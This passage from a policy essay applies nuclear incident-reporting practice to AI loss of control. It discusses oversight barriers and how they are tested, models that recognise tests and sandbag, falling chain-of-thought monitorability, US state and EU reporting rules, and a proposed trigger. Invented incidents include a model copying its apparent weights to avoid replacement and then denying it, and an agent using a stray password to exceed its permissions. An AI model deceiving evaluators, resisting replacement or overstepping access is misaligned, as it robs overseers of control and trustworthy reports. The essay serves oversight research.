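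Bounded loss of control is at about the right distance from the worst outcomes, but defining it by a dollar threshold causes problems. In 130 works, the group found only 12 scenarios concrete enough for their cost to be estimated. The lowest estimate was about $30 billion, more than 20 times the threshold, so none of the scenarios helps to decide where the lower boundary belongs. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the work, calls the categories approximate. A more basic problem is that a dollar threshold measures harm that has already happened. An AI system running on machines its developer could not reach would count as a deviation at most if it had not yet done anything there, because it would have cost almost nothing. Similarly, defining core damage by the number of people injured would have excluded Three Mile Island.

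A definition based on the state of the controls avoids this problem. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) studies AI agents that write code inside the companies that develop them. It defines loss of control in that setting as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes an AI system makes in time to prevent serious harm. This definition is the closest equivalent to core damage. If a company were unable to halt an agent for an hour, then regained control with no harm done, the event would still count.

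A developer would still have to make the definition specific by stating, for example, how quickly it must be able to stop every copy of an agent and which changes it must be able to undo. The definition covers only internal use, where agents may be able to alter the company's own code and perhaps the systems that train and test them. Products in public use would need a separate definition.

It is also less certain that this state lies on the path to catastrophe. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes scenarios in which people passively cede control, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that humans can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. Neither path has to include a moment when an engineer tries to stop a program and can't. A precursor program built on this end state would miss those paths. (The Singapore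 document also discusses tracking "precursor capabilities", such as resisting shutdown. These are things a model can do, whereas a precursor in the nuclear sense is something that happened at a plant.)

### Seven barriers and their tests

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that loss of control requires an AI system to be capable of undermining human control, have a propensity to do so, and operate somewhere that gives it the opportunity. Developers can't remove much of the capability without making their systems less useful, so most barriers act on propensity and opportunity. The table lists the main barriers and what "degraded" could mean for each. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model.

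| Barrier | Degraded when | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Trained behavior | The model breaks rules more often than the developer accepted at release | Count violations over many realistic tasks |
| Limits on access and permissions | An agent can reach or do more than its task requires | Compare actual permissions with an approved list |
| Isolation of test environments | A connection exists that the design does not allow | Check connections before and during each run |
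| Monitoring | Monitors catch fewer violations, cover less activity or raise alerts later than the specification requires | Plant known examples of misbehavior |
| Human review | Reviewers miss faults they should catch, or have more work than they can check properly | Plant faults among the normal work and track workload |
| Protection of model weights | An unregistered copy exists, or somebody can reach the weights without the required approvals | Check all copies against a register and test the copying alerts |
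| Shutdown and recovery | Stopping every copy or restoring damaged systems takes too long | Run timed drills |

Some of these measurements resemble ones that Carlucci and colleagues recommend for audits. They suggest tracking how much activity the monitors cover, the time from alert to intervention, the amount of agent-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to permission rules. The register of weights comes from the EU Code, whose signatories agree to keep a secure record of every device and location that stores the parameters of an unreleased model.

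Planting known examples to test whether monitors catch them is the nearest equivalent to starting a standby diesel generator every month to test that it works. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) analyzes a proposed deployment in which a "periodic evaluator" tests the monitors and human auditors on a schedule, for instance with simulated attacks.

Such a test also needs a pass mark. Nuclear plants take their pass marks from the technical specifications in their licenses. An AI developer could take its own from its safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. If the safety case assumes that a monitor catches 95 percent of planted violations, and it catches only 80 percent in the latest test, the monitor is degraded even if the model has done nothing wrong.

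The EU Code already does part of this. The more a signatory's case for accepting a risk depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly it agrees to test that safeguard. Signatories must consider whether the safeguard works as planned, whether anything has circumvented it, and how likely its effectiveness is to change. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so one company could accept a result that another would treat as a failure.

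Somebody also has to keep the standard up to date. Carlucci and colleagues found that developers' published safety frameworks describe how access limits and isolated environments work but don't name anyone responsible for the policies behind them. The frameworks also name an authority for widening a deployment but none for narrowing it. The companies may have assigned these responsibilities without disclosing it. If they haven't, an agent's permissions could still match the approved list years after the list stopped making sense.

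### Why a model is harder to test than a pump

Several of these barriers are no harder to test than a pump. An engineer can check a network connection, count copies of the weights or time a shutdown drill without involving the model. Trained behavior is harder to test, as is any monitor that depends on what the model reveals about itself.

Unlike a pump, an AI model may perform differently when it detects that it is being tested. Leading models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report reproduces reasoning from OpenAI's o3 model that raises the possibility that a prompt is a test and, in one case, that the model should deliberately do badly. In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests when their instructions stated that high scores would restrict their deployment.

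The effect on a measured failure rate can be large. Suppose a model would break a rule in 1 percent of real tasks, but recognizes nine out of ten tests and behaves perfectly in those. The tests will show violations in

0.1 × 1% = 0.1%

of cases, ten times too few. Running more tests of the same kind would only make the wrong figure more precise.

Training a model not to evade oversight has reduced evasion in early results but not eliminated it, and penalizing evasion can produce a model whose outputs evade the monitor instead of meeting the intended goal. Apollo Research argued in May 2026 that evaluators need deeper access to models' internals, since observing behavior may no longer be enough. The EU Code provides for some of this access. Evaluation teams are supposed to get, where appropriate, a model's internal activations and the version with the fewest safeguards, and the Code considers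 at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations.

### Monitors that read a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A monitor, often another AI model, can read this text and raise an alert if the text reveals a plan to break a rule. Monitorability is the extent to which the chain of thought contains evidence of the misbehavior when a model misbehaves.

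Monitorability can fall sharply from one model to the next. In September 2026, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Its system card, which describes the model's tests and risks, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card as finding monitorability significantly lower than in the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, across most lengths of output. *Astra is hard to monitor* (2026), a commentary on the card, describes one set of tests in which the testers did not alter the model's signals to the monitor and another in which they gave the model an incentive to evade monitoring.

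Forkast also reports the card's figures for controllability, which is how well a model can shape its written reasoning on request. Controllability rose from 16.1 percent in GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9 percent in Astra. Forkast calls this an improvement, but a model that can shape its reasoning on request can presumably also leave out what a monitor is looking for.

OpenAI concludes in the card that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. This conclusion rests largely on tests in which the model was told to evade them, so it is evidence of Astra's ability to do so rather than its tendency. OpenAI saw no sign of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text, which suggests the risk may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. In its evaluations, Astra was also less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions.

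So one barrier apparently improved while another got worse, and it is hard to say whether the combination is safer. The evidence for better behavior comes from evaluations, which a model may recognize as tests. Reading the model's reasoning is one of the main ways to find out whether it did.

Forkast attributes the decline to recurrent depth, a design in which a model passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly, so more of the computation never appears as text. The experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried that other companies would adopt the technique and extend it until no human could follow a model's reasoning, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. Such a standard could give monitors a common pass mark, which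 they now lack.

### When a new model arrives

When a plant replaces a pump, it usually installs a similar one, and analysts can use decades of data from pumps like it. A new AI model, however, can behave quite differently from the old one. Carlucci and colleagues call this a "model swap discontinuity", in which the agent changes overnight while the monitors are still calibrated to its predecessor. The barrier may then work less well than its last test showed, even though nothing in the monitoring system has broken.

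The new model also makes the old test record less useful. If a model completes 3,000 independent, realistic tests without a violation, we can be 95 percent confident that its true violation rate is below about one in 1,000. Its successor starts with no tests of its own, though the earlier record is still some evidence if the two models are closely related. The change in monitorability between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra shows how risky it is to assume they are.

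The sensible response is to retest the barriers before giving a new model the old one's permissions, and to withhold those permissions if the barriers fall short. OpenAI did something similar during training in August 2026. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release while it hardened its research environments and extended its monitoring to more activity. A nuclear plant with inoperable equipment must do much the same, but its license specifies in advance how long it may keep running.

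### The systems-theoretic objection

Some safety engineers use systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method established in aviation and other hazardous industries, because they think a list of barriers is the wrong place to start. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) explains the method's premise that a system becomes unsafe when the people and machines controlling it no longer keep it within safe limits. This can happen even when every component does what its designers intended.

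An analyst using STPA first lists the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they get. For each control action, such as shutting down an agent, the analyst asks how it could be unsafe:

- Nobody takes the action when it is needed.
- Somebody takes it when it causes a hazard.
- It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order.
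- It stops too soon or lasts too long.

The last step is to work out why each of these might happen.

Timing shows what this adds. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI halts a flagged process if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert was false. Suppose an agent takes one action every ten seconds and could do serious damage in 100 actions. It could take 180 in half an hour, so a halt at the deadline would come too late. The monitor, the staff and the off switch would all have worked. (Staff may well act sooner, since the 30 minutes is only a limit.)

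Carlucci and colleagues also describe how ordinary work can wear down safeguards. This can happen even if no model is trying to escape control. Permission exceptions accumulate, staff remove alerts that never seem to catch anything, and the amount of code grows faster than the number of reviewers. Agents also write some of the tests and documentation against which people judge later work, so any systematic bias can become part of the standard. Reading an agent's explanation of a change before the change itself may influence even a careful reviewer.

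The researchers decided against using fault trees and event trees, the diagrams behind the NRC's scores. They argue that these methods trace accidents to the failure of individual parts and assume a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may lack. They also see no basis for numerical estimates, because there is no established way to break the paths to loss of control into steps, no catastrophic case has occurred, and tests of propensity are immature.

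Three Mile Island partly supports the case for STPA. The operators cut back the emergency pumps because of misleading feedback, which STPA would classify as a control action stopped too soon. But the NRC's fault trees can also include operator errors if someone thinks of them first, which STPA is meant to help with.

Mylius cites some evidence that it does, from a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects in the company's services. Google judged that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is the company's own assessment in hindsight, and the pilot concerned reliability rather than AI.

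A regulator cannot use STPA to decide which of 200 reports to read first. Carlucci and colleagues do not rank their hazards because the data needed to do so isn't public. They also acknowledge that other analysts could produce a different list from the same sources, and they have not confirmed that the hazards occur at any real company. One of their methods, which examines everyday variation in how people and systems work, assumes that nobody is deliberately working against the controls, an assumption that a model would violate by evading its monitors.

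Developers can combine the two approaches by using STPA to decide what the barriers are, what each must do, and how fast. A barrier would then count as degraded if it breaks, acts too late, has no one responsible for it, or no longer suits the current model. When something goes wrong, the list of barriers shows which protections were still working, information that precursor analysis requires.

Gradual weakening of a safety barrier would still be easy to miss between incidents, as it was at Davis-Besse before 2002. Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits and formal procedures for managing changes, because the results can give warning before control is lost. They also count a lack of such checks as a warning sign, which would apply to a developer that cannot say when it last tested its monitor.

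## A reporting trigger for degraded AI barriers

Suppose a developer's monitor catches 80 percent of planted violations, but its safety case is based on a rate of 95 percent. Unless a rule requires the developer to report the result, it can repair the monitor and tell nobody. Three US states have passed laws that require developers of the most capable AI models to report certain incidents, and companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice commit to doing the same. Neither the state laws nor the Code would require the developer to report the weak monitor as an incident.

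### Three state laws with one definition

California was the first state to pass a law specifically on the safety of frontier models, the most advanced AI models. Its governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026, according to a law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first such law to require independent safety audits. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

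Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the same core template in all three laws. Each requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", and a committee analysis by the California State Assembly lists the same four kinds that appear in the New York and Illinois texts:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
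- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer in order to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.

Every clause except the one on deception is triggered only by harm. If a thief copied a model's weights, or a company lost control of a model for a week, neither event would meet those clauses unless it injured someone or did catastrophic damage.

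Only the deception clause could apply to a failed barrier when nobody was hurt. It applies when a model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. The clause exempts deception in tests that are meant to provoke it, and it covers other deception only if the way the model acted shows "materially increased" catastrophic risk.

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the text of the amended RAISE Act, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

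The exception for evaluations is sensible, because developers should be able to provoke bad behavior in tests without reporting it each time. It is also fairly narrow. If a model unexpectedly deceives its developer during a test of its hacking skills, the exception arguably does not apply, because the test was not designed to elicit deception.

The condition about risk is harder to meet. Suppose an agent skips a required security check and writes a false log entry to hide it. The agent has deceived its developer and defeated a control, but one false log entry may not demonstrate a greater risk of 50 deaths. The developer is the first to judge whether it does, usually with incomplete information and some incentive to conclude that the risk hasn't changed.

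The clause also leaves out barriers that fail without any deception. An agent can leave its test environment through a misconfigured connection and then return to its task without deceiving anyone. A software update can stop a monitor from working with no involvement from the model. A reactor operator would have to report a comparable failure of a safety function, whatever the cause.

### The trigger New York dropped

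An earlier version of the New York State Senate bill, S. 6953-A, had a broader trigger. It would have required developers to disclose "the critical failure of any technical or administrative controls" within 72 hours, along with the theft or escape of model weights and cases where a model autonomously did something no user had asked for. An incident did not have to injure anyone, but it had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

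This was the closest any of the three states came to the nuclear rule. The drafting had problems, since a model does many harmless things that no user requested, and "critical failure" had no definition. The amended law solved them by removing the control-failure trigger and adopting California's definition. Developers in New York will therefore have to plan for a model that circumvents oversight, because the law requires their published safety frameworks to cover that risk, but they may not have to report it when a model does so.

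Other parts of the state laws may reveal some of these failures later. In New York and Illinois, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. From 2028, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires annual audits that include a detailed assessment of a large developer's internal controls. A monitor failure in January might appear in an April summary or in an audit the following year, if the document's author considered it important.

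### The EU Code of Practice

The Code asks signatories to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Most of these incidents involve harm, with deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. But signatories also have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which someone steals a model's weights or the model copies them out itself. A stolen copy is reportable under the Code before anyone has used it, whereas the state laws' clause on weights applies only after an injury.

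Another duty in the Code resembles nuclear practice more closely. For each model, signatories file a report that justifies accepting its risks, and they agree to update the report if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. A near miss can provide those grounds. The weak monitor might well qualify, but the signatory would only have to revise the report within a reasonable time, rather than alert anyone within days.

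| Rule | Closest trigger to a failed barrier | Harm required for that trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 CFR 50.72 | A principal barrier is seriously degraded, or the plant is in an unanalyzed condition that significantly degrades safety | None | 8 hours | NRC |
| California SB 53 | A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring | None, but the event must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk | 15 days from discovery | Governor's Office of Emergency Services |
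| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | Same as California | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | 72 hours from reasonable belief | State emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| EU Code of Practice | A serious cybersecurity breach, including loss of model weights | None beyond the breach | 5 days | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

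Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives the California deadline, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) identifies the recipient. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death. In New York and Illinois, the developer must then tell the appropriate authority, such as the police.

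The reports can also be very short. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. A developer could meet these requirements in a paragraph without mentioning which barriers still worked, so nobody could estimate how close the event came to something worse. An LER gives an analyst much more information.

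### Ortega's proposal

Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research worked out a broader trigger before any of the state laws existed. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. This is a safety case about threats such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. It makes specific claims and supports each with evidence, such as an experiment showing that access to the model does not make novices better at finding software vulnerabilities.

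An incident is then any event that weakens a claim in the case. The developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering one, and the agency could investigate and require changes at every relevant developer.

Ortega takes much of this from existing regulators, including the NRC. One of his precedents is a 2024 report from the Millstone plant in Connecticut, where the secondary containment had not worked for eight hours. The plant had to report the failure even though there was no sign of a meltdown that would have required the containment.

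He illustrates his own rule with a developer that acknowledges its model could help with a cyberattack but claims that its guardrails are robust against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. The developer then discovers that someone has used the model to prepare a phishing attack on electricity grid employees. This weakens the claim about guardrails even if no employee has opened a message yet, so the developer telephones the agency six hours later.

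Ortega's trigger has an advantage over a broader definition because the developer does much of the thinking in advance. He compares it with the OECD's definition of a serious AI hazard, which covers events that "could plausibly lead to" various serious harms. A response team that finds its model about to amplify an attack on a water treatment plant might have no expert on call who knows whether serious harm is plausible. Under Ortega's proposal, the team would instead look for the claim in its own document.

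He acknowledges that a developer could reduce its reporting by making as few claims as possible, so he suggests that the agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. He also leaves open how much evidence is needed to weaken a claim and limits the proposal to publicly released models.

The lack of an evidence standard is the most serious of these. Suppose a case claims that a monitor catches 95 percent of violations, and testers plant 20 of them each week. If the claim is exactly right, at least one violation will still get through in

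1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

of weeks. Each miss is, by itself, a little evidence against the claim. A developer that read the rule literally would file reports most weeks about a monitor that was working as described, while a less careful one could dismiss almost anything as too weak to matter.

### Conditions that nobody analyzed

The NRC's criterion for unanalyzed conditions, meaning those that a plant's safety analysis does not cover, may be a better model. Most of the agency's other criteria depend on things AI developers generally lack, such as an engineering code that specifies how deep a crack may be. This criterion requires only a written analysis to compare the plant with.

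For AI, that analysis would be the safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe "in a given context", and that limit makes it useful here. If the argument depends on an agent having no internet access, people reviewing its code, and the monitor having been tested on the current model, then a change in any of these puts the system outside the context the argument covers.

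This trigger can cover failures that nobody thought to list as bad behaviors. It also applies when the model has done nothing unusual but, for example, someone has given it a new tool or moved it to a service whose logs the monitor cannot read.

Requiring developers to report significant conditions that the safety case did not analyze also partly reverses the incentive that troubles Ortega. A short safety case produces few reports if developers must report only what weakens its claims, but under this rule it leaves more conditions to report. A developer could still try to cover everything with a sentence like "our monitoring is adequate in all settings", so the rule would have to treat a condition as analyzed only if the safety case gives evidence about it.

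The main obstacle is that the state laws don't require safety cases. They require a framework describing how a company manages catastrophic risk in general, and large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. Neither document has to include a detailed argument that a particular system is safe under stated conditions. The justification in the EU Code's model reports comes closer to such an argument.

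Coverage of models before release is also patchy. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices align with SB 53 and the EU Code. The framework applies to externally deployed models, but to internal ones only "in some cases", for risks from circumventing oversight. Agents can also defeat barriers during training and testing, as several did in 2026, and a trigger tied to a document written at release would miss those cases.

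A safety case need not wait until release. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) says developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and it counts training and fine-tuning as development. A reactor's owner likewise needs a safety analysis before loading the fuel, long before selling electricity. A safety case for training could be shorter than one for release, since fewer people use the system, but it would have to state what the agents can reach, what contains them and who is watching them.

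### A sample trigger

The reporting rule below is one way to adapt the NRC's criteria to AI. It assumes that developers have written safety cases for training, internal use and release.

A developer must notify the authority if it discovers any of the conditions in clauses 1 to 3, whether or not they caused harm.

1. A safety barrier was seriously degraded. This means that it missed the pass mark in the safety case, or could not have done what the safety case relies on it to do.
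2. An AI system operated in a condition that the safety case does not analyze, and the condition significantly weakens the argument that the system is safe.
3. A single cause disabled two or more barriers, or could have done so, even if another barrier would have stopped the system.
4. The developer need not report misbehavior in a test designed to elicit it, if the test environment contained the behavior. Nor need it report planned downtime that the safety case allows, or the failure of one component with a working backup, unless the backup could have failed for the same reason. A result that misses a pass mark remains reportable.
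5. Notice is due 72 hours after the developer has a reasonable belief that a reportable condition existed, or 24 hours if the condition is continuing. A developer that still cannot tell seven days after first noticing a problem must give notice anyway, and may retract it later.

The phrase "could have" serves the same purpose as in the nuclear rule. The 72-hour deadline matches those in New York and Illinois, so a developer would not need a separate timetable. The seven-day limit adds a deadline for evaluating an ambiguous finding, which the NRC's 2024 guidance lacks.

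### Three invented incidents

A software update stops a company's coding agents from sending their logs to the monitor. Nobody notices for nine days, during which the agents complete 40,000 tasks. Engineers then restore the connection, run the monitor on saved copies of the logs and find no violations.

This is clearly reportable, because for nine days the monitor could not have caught anything. If the human reviewers use the monitor's alerts to choose which tasks to inspect, the same update disabled their review too, and the single-cause clause also applies. The clean result afterwards is reassuring about the agents but irrelevant to whether the barrier worked. The state laws would not require the company to report this, since no model deceived anyone and nobody was hurt.

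At a second company, testers give a model a reason to avoid being replaced and leave fake files that look like its own weights within reach. The model copies them in 3 percent of runs and denies it when asked, but it stays inside the test environment. The testers designed the situation to elicit this behavior, so the company has nothing to report if its safety case assumes the model will do this in up to 5 percent of such tests. If the model had copied the files in 30 percent of runs, the company would have to report that one of its barriers, the model's trained behavior, had missed its pass mark. Without the last sentence of clause 4, the exclusion for tests would keep the most useful results from being reported.

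The third incident is borderline. A coding agent needs to rerun a failed build and finds a password that an engineer left in a configuration file. It uses the password to restart another team's server, which its approved permissions do not allow. The monitor raises an alert after 40 minutes, within the one-hour limit in its specification. An engineer cancels the password, and the restart does no damage.

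If the safety case covers stray passwords and relies on the monitor to catch their use within an hour, with evidence that an agent could do little damage in that time, the company does not have to report, because it has analyzed the condition and the barrier worked. If the company assumed in its safety case that agents can never obtain extra passwords, the agent was operating in an unanalyzed condition, and the company has to decide whether that condition significantly weakened its argument. It probably did not if the password could only restart one server.

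Suppose, however, that engineers discover on the fourth day that the same password would have let the agent change the monitor's settings. One engineer's mistake could then have disabled both the access limits and the monitoring, so the company must report, even though the agent never touched the monitor. If the engineers had still been unsure after seven days, the company would have had to give notice and retract it if the password turned out to be harmless. Whether the company must report depends on what the agent could have done with the password, which usually takes longer to establish than what it did.

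### Over-reporting

A rule this broad could flood the authority with minor faults. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine cases of incident reporting in safety-critical industries, lists the level of risk materialization as one of seven basic design choices. The less a risk has to materialize before it must be reported, the more reports there will be. AI agents also complete far more tasks than a reactor has equipment failures, so a tiny rate of misbehavior could still produce thousands of events.

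The sample trigger limits the number of reports by counting degraded barriers instead of individual violations. If one software fault lets 400 violations past a monitor, the developer files one report about the fault. The NRC discards most LERs at the first screening, so even a rule that produces mostly unimportant reports can be manageable. Nobody knows how many reports the trigger would produce for AI, but few companies train models large enough for the state laws to apply.

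Pass marks can also control false alarms if the tests are large enough. Suppose testers plant 100 violations each week, and the monitor fails if it misses ten or more. The table compares a monitor that still catches 95 percent with one that now catches only 80 percent.

| Monitor's true catch rate | Fails one test | Fails two independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 2.8% | 0.08% |
| 80 percent | 99.8% | 99.5% |

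Reporting every failed test would produce one or two false alarms a year from the sound monitor. If the developer immediately repeated each failed test and reported only a second failure, there would be about one false alarm in 24 years, and the developer would still almost always catch the decline to 80 percent. The calculation assumes that the planted violations resemble real ones, which is harder to achieve than planting enough of them.

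A developer could also avoid reports by testing less, much as commenters in 1983 feared that a duty to report evacuations would discourage plants from evacuating. The safety case should therefore specify how often to test each barrier, and a missed test should count as a failure to meet the pass mark. It also helps if the law penalizes failure to report a fault rather than the fault itself. New York's law does this for incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

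### Vagueness and self-written rules

"Seriously degraded" and "significantly weakens" are vague, and a company facing a penalty will want to know what they mean. An AI authority could publish paired examples of reportable and non-reportable conditions, as the NRC does. For example, a stray password that opens one server might not be reportable, while one that also gives access to the monitor would be. The first set of examples would be poor because the authority would have few real reports to base it on.

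The state laws are also vague, because their deception clause depends on whether an event demonstrates a "materially increased" risk of a catastrophe that has never happened. An engineer can more easily judge whether a monitor could have performed its function last week.

A stronger objection is that each company would write the safety case used to judge its own failures. A company that expects its monitor to catch 60 percent of violations would report less than one that expects 95 percent, so its lower standard would make it look safer. Government review before release, as Ortega suggests, would help, as would minimum pass marks for barriers that every developer uses. Both require an authority with enough expertise to tell a weak safety case from a strong one. Until such an authority exists, the number of reports a company files would be a bad measure of its safety.

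A developer could adopt such a trigger without a new law. New York will require large developers to comply with the safety frameworks they publish, and its attorney general can seek penalties if they do not. A company that put the sample trigger in its framework would therefore make it enforceable from January 2027. The company could later remove the trigger, as long as it published the new version and a justification within 30 days.

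## Scoring AI events without a plant risk model

A report that an AI barrier was degraded does not show how close the event came to something worse. For a reactor, an NRC analyst marks the broken equipment as failed in a model of the plant and calculates the chance of core damage. AI developers lack what this calculation requires, which is a model of each system checked against experience, failure rates for the system's parts, a design that changes little from year to year, and barriers independent enough for analysts to multiply their failure probabilities.

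*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why the reactor method doesn't transfer directly. An engineer can estimate a power grid's reliability by listing its generators, lines and breakers and combining their failure rates, but nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts like these. An AI system's behavior can also change with further training or a new release, and it may fail in ways no analyst has thought of. The paper compares the problem to modeling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while it runs.

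It is also hard to check an AI risk model against reality. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of 22 experts, points out that insurers can compare flood models with flood records, whereas the AI catastrophes that risk models describe have not happened and the near misses are poorly documented. A reporting rule for degraded barriers would create records of some of those near misses.

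Reactor analysts started with rough models too, but they already knew what each pump was for and had some idea how often pumps fail.

### Risk models for AI

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for a catastrophe caused by an AI far more intelligent than humans. The catastrophe requires six conditions: such an AI is possible, someone builds the self-improving system that leads to it, containment fails, humans fail to give it safe goals, it does not make its own goals safe, and nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals. Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because many were highly uncertain, but they suggested that the tree could help people choose which precursor events to monitor. The tree is too coarse to score an incident at a company, because every kind of escape from a test environment would come under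 "containment fails".

Wisakanto and colleagues do ask for probabilities. Their assessors go through a system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, what it can reach, and the parts of society it could affect. For each one, they describe a path to harm and break it into steps. A simple path for misuse might be:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, given the capability) × P(harm, given misuse)

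Test results can support the estimate for a step. If testers get past a safety filter in 30 percent of attempts, for example, the assessor considers how realistic the tests were and uses the result as partial evidence. The assessor then chooses one of nine likelihood bands, from above one in ten to below one in a trillion, and one of six severity bands. A table converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. When several paths start from the same group of system properties, the summary shows the highest level, so that milder paths don't lower the reported risk.

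This method assesses a whole system in advance, but an analyst could adapt it to events by assigning a probability of 1 to each step that occurred, as the NRC does. Suppose a path has four steps with probabilities of 1 in 100, 1 in 10, 1 in 10 and 1 in 10, for an overall probability of 10⁻⁵. If the first two steps occur and the third does not, the event scores 10⁻², because the analyst still gives the third and fourth steps their usual probabilities of 1 in 10.

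The result would depend heavily on who did the analysis. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that two teams might reach different risk levels, and they leave correlated failures across several AI systems to future research. Keeping the highest estimate is a sensible precaution when deciding whether to release a system. When ranking events, however, it will tend to give an incident a higher score if ten people examine it than if two do, because ten people will think of more paths.

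### Expert estimates

Malcolm Murray and colleagues published a more numerical method in 2025, which Jackson and colleagues summarize. Analysts choose representative scenarios and break each into the frequency of the initiating event, the chance that each later step succeeds, and the size of the harm. Historical data provide baseline values, and experts then estimate how much an AI model with certain test results would change each one. A computer simulation combines their estimates into a range for the expected annual damage.

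Researchers have applied this method to cyberattacks, taking the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. No equivalent catalogue exists for loss of control, so the experts would have to agree on the steps before estimating anything. Few people know both AI and the relevant field well enough to give meaningful estimates.

Some researchers have used language models instead of human experts to estimate risk. This saves time but is circular, because the model may resemble the one it is assessing. For example, a developer would have reason to distrust its newest model's score for an incident involving a copy of that model.

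Jackson and some of her colleagues also proposed using a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each factor can depend on others. It can represent that a model good at one step of an attack is probably good at the next. But the number of probabilities grows quickly, since a factor with ten yes-or-no causes has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations of causes. A standard network also cannot contain loops, so it is poorly suited to representing an attacker and a defender who keep reacting to each other.

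Some workshop participants doubted that such detail is worth having when the data are poor, since it can give a false sense of accuracy. The models may also cover only a fraction of possible scenarios, so their totals may be closer to a lower bound on the risk than to a best estimate.

### Scales that count the remaining barriers

Another option is to skip the probabilities and count the protections that were still working. The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) does this for some nuclear events. Countries use the scale to tell the public how serious an event was. It runs from level 1, an anomaly, to level 7, a major accident, with level 0 for events of no safety significance. The criteria are in the International Atomic Energy Agency's *INES User's Manual* (2009).

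Levels 1 to 3 can apply to events that released nothing but weakened defence in depth, the successive layers of protection at a plant. For facilities other than operating power reactors, such as fuel plants, the rating takes four steps:

1. Work out how high the event would have rated if every layer had failed.
2. Count the independent safety layers that remained.
3. Look up the basic rating in the table below.
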